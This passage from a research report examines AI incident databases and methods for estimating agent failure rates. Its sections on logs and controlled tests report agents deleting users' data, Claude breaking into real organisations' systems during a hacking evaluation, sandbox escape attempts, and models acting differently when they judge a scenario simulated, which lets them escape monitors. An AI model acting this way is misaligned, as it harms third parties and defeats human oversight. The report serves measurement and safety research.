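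| Same product and action | Groups that shared a pair such as "Claude" and "deleted data", fell within 60 days and had a similarity of at least 0.15 | 690 |
| Review of groups with three or more posts | Merged two groups and split two others | 698 |

Most of the duplicates came from one story, about the deleted emails of Meta's alignment director. Merging its 112 posts into one incident removed 111 of the 197 duplicates. The other 783 posts described 697 incidents, or about 1.1 posts per incident.

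Automatic merging can chain separate incidents together. If post A is within 60 days of post B, and B is within 60 days of C, all three can end up in one group even if A and C are months apart. This happened to six posts about Claude deleting data between December 2025 and March 2026. The users had lost different things, including a mobile app directory, a database and a Downloads folder, and the review separated the posts into six incidents.

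This review did not cover pairs of posts, so some pairs may still be false merges. The reviewed groups listed in the paper account for 152 of the 197 surplus posts, which leaves at most 45 unreviewed pairs. If all 45 were false merges, there would be 743 incidents instead of 698.

Some of the review's decisions are doubtful. It counted 11 posts about Claude deleting a home directory as one incident, although the posts span 90 days and the reviewers normally treated a span of more than 60 days as a sign of separate events. It also counted five posts about Replit as five incidents. But the paper describes one as a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another as a follow-up about a wiped codebase, and a third as a round-up of failures by several agents. The five posts probably describe two Replit incidents. The paper's software list includes Claude Opus 4.6 for "manual review",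 so a language model probably made at least some of these decisions.

Other duplicates could have remained unmerged. The second stage recognises only 20 product and company names, so two differently worded posts about an agent outside that list would stay separate.

Merging errors are unlikely to explain the observatory's rise in incidents. Even if the first month had no undetected duplicates, 124 of the last month's 319 incidents would have to be undetected duplicates for the growth to fall from 4.9-fold to 3-fold.

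Allmendinger and colleagues told their model to keep records separate when in doubt, because wrongly merging two incidents erases one of them, while missing a merge leaves a duplicate. This suits a collection that people search for examples, but it probably makes the total of 9,001 incidents somewhat too high. Someone estimating a total would want the two kinds of error to balance.

Late news coverage creates duplicates in the OECD's monitor. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be misclassified as separate events. Coverage of a lawsuit filed a year after a death could therefore be recorded as a new incident. A language model compares each new event with the ten most similar existing ones. This should catch some duplicates, but it evidently misses many.

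In Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm, a language model found 8 matching entries in the monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025, which is too few to establish a trend.

### Entries that cover many events

A composite record describes many events in one entry. For the same question about self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many harms each matching AIID entry represented. The total depended almost entirely on whether it included composite records.

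| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| Entries about individual people | 2 | 6 |
| Estimated harms in all matching entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |

Three of the twelve entries for 2025 were reports of safety tests, and three were composites. Nearly all of the estimated harms came from two of the composites. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as self-harm. The totals are a misleading guide to the trend in harm, because they grew at least 5,000-fold in a year while the number of entries about individuals tripled.

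The composites also differed from the other entries in measuring exposure to risk rather than harm. OpenAI's figure helps estimate how many conversations carry a risk, but a user who shows signs of suicidal thoughts has not necessarily received a harmful reply. Adding the figure to a list of individual cases therefore mixes exposure with harm.

The OECD's monitor has the opposite problem, because it can count hundreds of incidents as one. Its entry on the CLTR study of nearly 700 cases draws on 15 news articles. The monitor's language model labelled 14 of them as incidents and one as a hazard. The monitor gives an event its most common label, so it recorded the study as a single incident. Its entry on the Loss of Control Observatory's July figures likewise treats more than 300 reported incidents as one.

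This fits the OECD's definition, which allows an incident to be a "series of events". But it makes the monitor's total depend on how researchers publish their results. If the observatory released figures weekly instead of monthly, and newspapers covered each release, the monitor could gain four entries a month instead of one. Some failures may also be counted twice, once in their own entry and once in the entry about the study.

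Repeated failures also raise the question of how many incidents to record, even when they don't come from a single study or round-up. If a faulty update makes an agent delete files belonging to 500 users, editors could record one incident or 500. Paeth and colleagues point out that most AI incidents are not unique, because the same systems operate in many people's everyday lives. The AIID's editors have proposed recording repeated failures as *variants*, which have the same cause, system and kind of harm as a known incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) gives the example of a checkpoint system that misidentifies Palestinians, where each misidentification would be a variant. Recording variants saves editors work but makes individual events harder to cite.

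Someone looking for new kinds of failure would count the 500 deletions as one incident, while someone calculating a failure rate would need all 500. Compilers can serve both by recording whether each entry describes a single event, a repeated failure or a study, along with the lowest and highest plausible number of events. They should also link each study to any of its cases that have their own entries, so readers can leave out the study when they add up the events.

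## Ways to estimate a true failure rate

A collection that counts all 500 deletions separately still lacks unreported failures and the number of sessions without failures. The table lists six ways to fill one or both gaps.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxies | User numbers, market shares, the share of use that is relevant | Exposure | The proxies fit the products and the period |
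| Capture–recapture | Two lists of incidents and their overlap | Number of incidents | Being on one list doesn't change the chance of being on the other |
| Session sampling | Random sessions and a written definition of failure | Failures per session | Reviewers can recognise a failure from the log |
| User surveys | Answers from a random sample of users | Rate of noticed failures | People notice, remember and reply |
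| Controlled tests | Fixed tasks, run many times | Failures per test run | The tasks resemble real use |
| Mandatory reports | Companies' reports, plus exposure | Rate of reportable failures | Companies find their failures and report them |

### Building exposure from proxies

When nobody publishes the exposure, researchers can sometimes piece it together from other figures. Mengesha and colleagues did this for conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They also estimated how many of those conversations failed, meaning that the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or didn't discourage them. The calculation has five steps:

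1. Take ChatGPT's weekly users (140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025) and fill in the other months with straight lines.
2. Keep the 18% who are in the United States.
3. Divide by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms, which fell from about 75% to 60%, to include other companies' users.
4. Multiply by 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
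5. Multiply by the share of those conversations assumed to fail: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

For January 2024, the first three steps give about 34 million US users, and the fourth gives about 50,000 relevant conversations a week. The table shows each year's totals beside the individual cases in two incident databases.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
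| Failing conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Failure rate | 60% | 33% |
| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 |
| Individual cases in the OECD's monitor | 1 | 3 |

By this estimate, failing conversations rose by about two thirds while the failure rate fell by almost half. The databases don't show the fall in the rate. Dividing the AIID's cases by the number of relevant conversations gives one case per 2 million in both years, although a single extra case in 2024 would have changed that year's figure by half.

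The fall in the rate depends entirely on the fifth step. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of failing conversations by multiplying the number of relevant ones by an assumed share, which was 60% for 2024. Dividing failing conversations by relevant ones therefore returns the assumed share.

That input is probably much too high. It comes from tests in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which deliberately used conversations likely to produce bad replies. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. It also counted any reply that didn't fully comply with its guidelines as an error, and a reply could presumably fall short of those without encouraging self-harm.

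The size of the improvement is doubtful too. The assumed drop from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, but clinicians who compared replies to difficult self-harm conversations found only 52% fewer undesired answers from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The last part of the drop, from 20% to 8%, is a 60% reduction and has better support, because OpenAI estimates that failures in real traffic fell by 65% after the August version.

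The next table recalculates the rates with other shares, using monthly user numbers reconstructed from the published inputs.

| Assumed failing share | 2024 rate | 2025 rate | Failing conversations in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, then 20%, then 8% (original) | 60% | 33% | 4.1 million |
| 60% for GPT-4o, 29% for both versions of GPT-5 | 60% | 43% | 5.2 million |
| 17% for GPT-4o, then 20%, then 8% | 17% | 14% | 1.7 million |
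| A tenth of the original shares | 6% | 3.3% | 0.4 million |

The second and third rows both apply the clinicians' 52%, but the second starts from the old model's assumed share and the third from the new model's. The rate falls in every row, though only slightly in the third.

The exposure estimate also has weaknesses. OpenAI's 0.15% describes ChatGPT in late 2025, but the calculation applies it to other companies' chatbots and to every month since January 2024. The figure leaves out people who only hint at suicidal thoughts. It may also include false alarms, which OpenAI accepts to catch enough real cases. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, a third of the 0.15% would be errors. Such an error, if constant, would change both years' totals but not the threefold growth between them.

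Mengesha and colleagues also simulated the uncertainty, using rough guesses that harm could be off by a factor of two and exposure by a factor of 1.5. In 59% of the simulations, exposure rose and the rate fell. In another 10% both rose, and the rest were too close to classify.

### Estimating the total from two overlapping lists

Capture–recapture began as a way to count wild animals. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch is marked. With incident databases, a record in the first database is a marked fish. The estimated total is

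N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incidents in the two databases and m is the number in both. (In this formula, N is the number of incidents and not the exposure.)

Suppose that one database holds 120 cases of agents deleting data, another holds 80, and 24 cases are in both. The first database then contains 30% of the second's cases. If it also contains 30% of all cases, there are 400 in total, and 224 of them are in neither database.

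This reasoning fails because famous incidents are likely to enter both databases, which makes the overlap large and the estimate of missing incidents too low. In the invented example below, each database independently records 80% of famous incidents and 2% of obscure ones.

| | Famous | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of incidents | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| In the first database | 80 | 18 | 98 |
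| In the second database | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| In both, on average | 64 | 0.36 | 64.36 |
| Estimate from the formula | 100 | 900 | 149 |

The formula gives an estimate of only 149 incidents when all 1,000 are treated as one group. Estimating the two groups separately would work in principle, but the overlap among obscure incidents would usually be 0 or 1. The formula gives no estimate if the overlap is 0, and it gives an estimate of 324 obscure incidents if the overlap is 1.

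Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same news sources, so an estimate from their overlap would be too low. Comparing the AIID with the published table of Reward Hacking in the Wild would give an estimate that is far too high, because that table leaves out every AIID record, which makes the overlap artificially small.

Unrecognised matches also inflate the estimate. If the compilers in the first example had missed 6 of the 24 shared cases, perhaps because two reports described the same deletion differently, the estimated total would have been 533.

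Two searches of one company's logs can also serve as the two lists. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems while trying to solve a simulated hacking exercise. Staff later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and, according to Anthropic, no others of similar severity.

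With n₁ = 3, n₂ = 4 and m = 3, the formula gives a total of four incidents. But the searches were far from independent. The same company designed both and already knew about the four incidents when it ran the second, and AI did much of the reading in both. An incident that looks harmless to an AI reviewer could escape both searches. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated.

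OpenAI compared an automated monitor's flags with separate reports from its employees. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported, as well as others they had not. This suggests that the monitor rarely misses the kinds of failure that employees notice, although the formula, taken literally, would imply that it missed nothing.

### Random samples of real sessions

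A company that keeps logs can avoid reporting bias by having people review a random sample of sessions. The reviewers need a written definition of failure and a fixed unit for counting failures, and they shouldn't know which sessions anyone complained about. If they find 40 failures in 2,000 randomly chosen sessions, the estimated failure rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 2.7%.

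The sample has to come from all the sessions of interest. Leaving out customers who don't let the company read their logs could bias the estimate, because those customers may use agents for different work. Reviewers will also miss failures that leave no trace in the log.

Measuring rare failures takes much larger samples. If an agent destroys data in 1 session out of 10,000, a sample of 2,000 sessions has only about a one in five chance of including such a failure. Finding 20 would take roughly 200,000 sessions, which is too many to read by hand. The company could have a model read them all and use a random hand-labelled sample to correct its labels, but as with the observatory's rejected posts, finding the cases the model missed would take a lot of reading by hand.

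Several organisations have published figures from large sets of logs. They measure such different things that nobody could sensibly rank them.

| Source | Records examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 20,574 coding sessions | Failures that developers objected to | 78 per 100 sessions |
| Tang and colleagues | The same sessions | Those with damage that was hard to reverse | Roughly 1 per 1,800 sessions |
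| SecurityBrief New Zealand, on OpenAI's internal coding agents | Tens of millions of task records over five months | Alerts of moderate severity | About 1,000 |
| Anthropic | 141,006 cybersecurity test runs | Runs that broke into real systems | 6, or 1 in 23,500 |

The first two rows come closest to a failure rate for ordinary use, though they leave out failures the developers didn't notice. The OpenAI figure counts alerts, many of which came from staff deliberately provoking the agents. In the same five months, nothing outside these exercises triggered the highest alert level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming.

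The rate calculated from Anthropic's figures also depends heavily on the denominator. The four incidents involved seven runs. Dividing those seven runs by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives a rate of 1 in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower than 1 in 23,500. The wider search included many records unrelated to hacking, such as other kinds of test and training runs, so most of those transcripts probably don't belong in the denominator. Even 141,006 may be too many, since that count includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did.

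Logs can contain failures that no public report could have revealed. When Anthropic published its first account, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. The fourth incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

Far more failures may be in the same position. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, the Axios story mentioned earlier, that many of the tens of thousands of episodes under investigation were not yet public. METR's list had only 44 entries that summer.

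Like the public counts, the Axios figure is not a failure rate. It combines incidents from real use and internal tests, including some tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it includes failed attempts. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused any real-world harm. Mills also points out that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. A company whose models misbehaved in 1.5% of 2 million tests would have 30,000 incidents to investigate.

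### Surveys of users

Surveys can reach people who would never post about a failure. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys for harms too private or diffuse for individual reports. But the results depend heavily on the questions and who answers them.

In *Poll*, the programmer Herb Sutter invited readers of his blog to say anonymously whether they had seen AI agents do harm, or had heard about such harm directly from someone who saw it. He introduced the question with a list of failures he had been hearing about, such as deleted production data, and a link to a new story of an agent that had destroyed a company's data.

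Open polls like this attract people with something to report. Suppose that 10,000 people read the post and 5% of them have seen an agent do harm. If 30% of those 500 people vote, but only 3% of the other 9,500 do, the poll receives 150 votes for "yes" and 285 for "no". About 34% of voters would then have seen harm, compared with 5% of readers, and a larger readership voting at the same rates would produce the same error.

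Including second-hand reports raises the figure again. If 5% of users have seen harm and everyone hears about the experiences of 20 other users, about 66% of people could truthfully answer "yes". Ten colleagues who heard about one deleted database could all report it. The poll is still a reasonable way to collect examples of harm, but its percentages are weak evidence of how often agents fail.

In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers the whole population, so everyone has a known chance of selection. For agents, the list might be a company's customer accounts. The researchers can then correct for groups they sampled more heavily and calculate a margin of error.

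Asking people whether an agent has *ever* failed gives a poor estimate of the failure rate, even with a good sample. If 1 in 1,000 sessions fails, someone who has run 100 sessions has a 10% chance of having experienced a failure, while someone who has run 2,000 has an 86% chance. As people accumulate sessions, the share who answer "yes" will rise even if the agents improve.

A survey gives a better estimate if it asks people how many sessions they ran in the past week and in how many of them a specific thing went wrong, such as the agent changing a file it had no permission to touch. If 1,000 respondents report 12,000 sessions, 180 of them with such a failure, the estimated rate is 1.5%. People may misjudge both numbers, and some will count a memorable failure from an earlier week. A company could check the session counts against its logs.

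A survey of randomly selected users can still overestimate the failure rate if people who have had trouble are more likely to reply, as probably happened in NHTSA's survey of Lexus owners. Surveys also miss failures that users never noticed, however the questions are worded, so they work much better for measuring how often agents delete files than how often they fake test results.

### Controlled tests

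Tests have an exact denominator because the researchers decide how many runs to conduct. For example, according to Mills, Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gives a rate of 1.5% for attempts to escape a sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain the agent). Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial tests in which the model could not complete its task without escaping.

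A test rate is therefore the chance of failure in a particular situation. To turn test rates into a rate for real use, researchers also need to know how often each situation arises:

p = Σ_s q_s · t_s

Here q_s is the share of real sessions that involve situation s, and t_s is the failure rate in tests of that situation. If 1 in 10,000 real sessions involved a task the agent could solve only by escaping, a test rate of 1.5% would imply 1.5 escape attempts per million sessions. If 1 in 100 did, the same test rate would imply 150 per million. Determining which estimate is closer requires data from real sessions.

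Test rates vary widely. After its four incidents, Anthropic built a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It would be wrong to quote 1.5%, 30% or 80% as "the rate at which Claude misbehaves."

Models may also behave differently when they think they are in a test. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. The real rate could be lower if the models would avoid such actions when they believed the target was real. But Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings a simulation while attacking real systems.

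Tests cover only situations that somebody thought of. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal misbehaviour this severe because they had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The company says that building tests that represent real use is an open research problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and the shortcomings of each.

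OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations allow a rare comparison between tests and real traffic. The table shows how much failures fell between the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5.

| Topic | Failures in tests | Fall in tests | Estimated fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
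| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% to 3% | 94% | About 80% |

The tests gave about the right improvement for self-harm but overstated it for the other two topics. One likely reason is that OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, as its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains. An old model will do unusually badly on a test made from its own failures. Some of those failures would have been due to chance, so even an equally good new model would probably score higher.

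### Mandatory reporting

Legal duties to report could replace voluntary posts with a nearly complete count, but the main laws on AI incidents cover too little to achieve this. The table is based on Mengesha and colleagues' summary of these laws.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
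| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers only | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as in California |

Suppose a coding agent deletes a small firm's customer records, and the firm spends two days restoring them from a backup. The two American laws would almost certainly not require a report, because the loss is far from catastrophic. In Europe, a coding agent is unlikely to count as a high-risk system, and Mengesha and colleagues consider the definition of a serious incident too narrow to cover many real harms. Yet most reports in Reward Hacking in the Wild describe failures no worse than this one.

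The reports that companies do file may never reach researchers. Neither American law requires the state to publish them, and the European reports go to different authorities with no duty to combine or publish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a Chinese rule that is broader in one respect. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems, but the providers are only required to report illegal content to the government.

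A duty to report also begins only when a company knows about an incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that Anthropic's search shows how expensive it is to find incidents. If two companies' models fail equally often and only one company searches its logs, that company will file all the reports and look worse. A law that required companies to search a random sample of their logs would reduce this problem.

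Mandatory crash reports for self-driving cars can be used to estimate a failure rate when mileage is also available. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 crashes with injury or property damage in NHTSA's records for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles even though the number of crashes nearly doubled.

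The mileage is much less certain than the crash count. The 2025 estimate depends on the share of all autonomous miles driven by Waymo, the largest operator, which could be 49% or 68% depending on the source. A 49% share would give a rate of about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and a 68% share about 7.5. Both rates are below the 2024 rate, but NHTSA's looser reporting rules from June 2025 may explain part of the fall.

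Reporting of ordinary events can be nearly complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the American aviation regulator's systems received reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. At that rate, 910 reports would imply 1,000 collisions, a much smaller correction than the 17-fold one for drug reactions. Reporting may be this complete partly because reports arrive through many channels. Most come from one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff supply 7%.

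Wei and Heim also warn that a single reporting system rarely works well for both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine are less willing to volunteer information. For agents, this suggests keeping mandatory reports of severe incidents separate from a protected channel for ordinary failures, such as unwanted deletions.

### What a public dataset should publish

Compilers of public collections can't measure a failure rate by themselves, but they can make it possible for others to estimate one. At a minimum, they should publish the following:

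- For each entry, the versions of the agent and its model, the date of the failure and the number of events covered, so that others can match failures to sessions.
- The original source or another stable identifier, so that others can find the same incident in a second database.
- The platforms, search terms, prompts, models and thresholds used for collection and labelling, with the date of every change.
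- The number of reports left after each step, including those the compilers collected but did not publish.
- Error rates for screening and labelling, from a random sample that people have checked.
- The unit of exposure they would use, and any figures they have for it.

Ezell and colleagues would add activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the agent used, which help explain an incident. Much of this material is too sensitive to publish. They recommend that developers and deployers keep it and give it to investigators on request. A public entry could then just state whether the logs still exist.

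Compilers can supply everything on the list except the exposure, which has to come from the companies that run the agents. A monthly count of sessions for each agent and version would be enough to start. Companies that consider exact counts commercially sensitive could round them, since reporting 143.6 million sessions as 144 million would change the failure rate by less than 1%.
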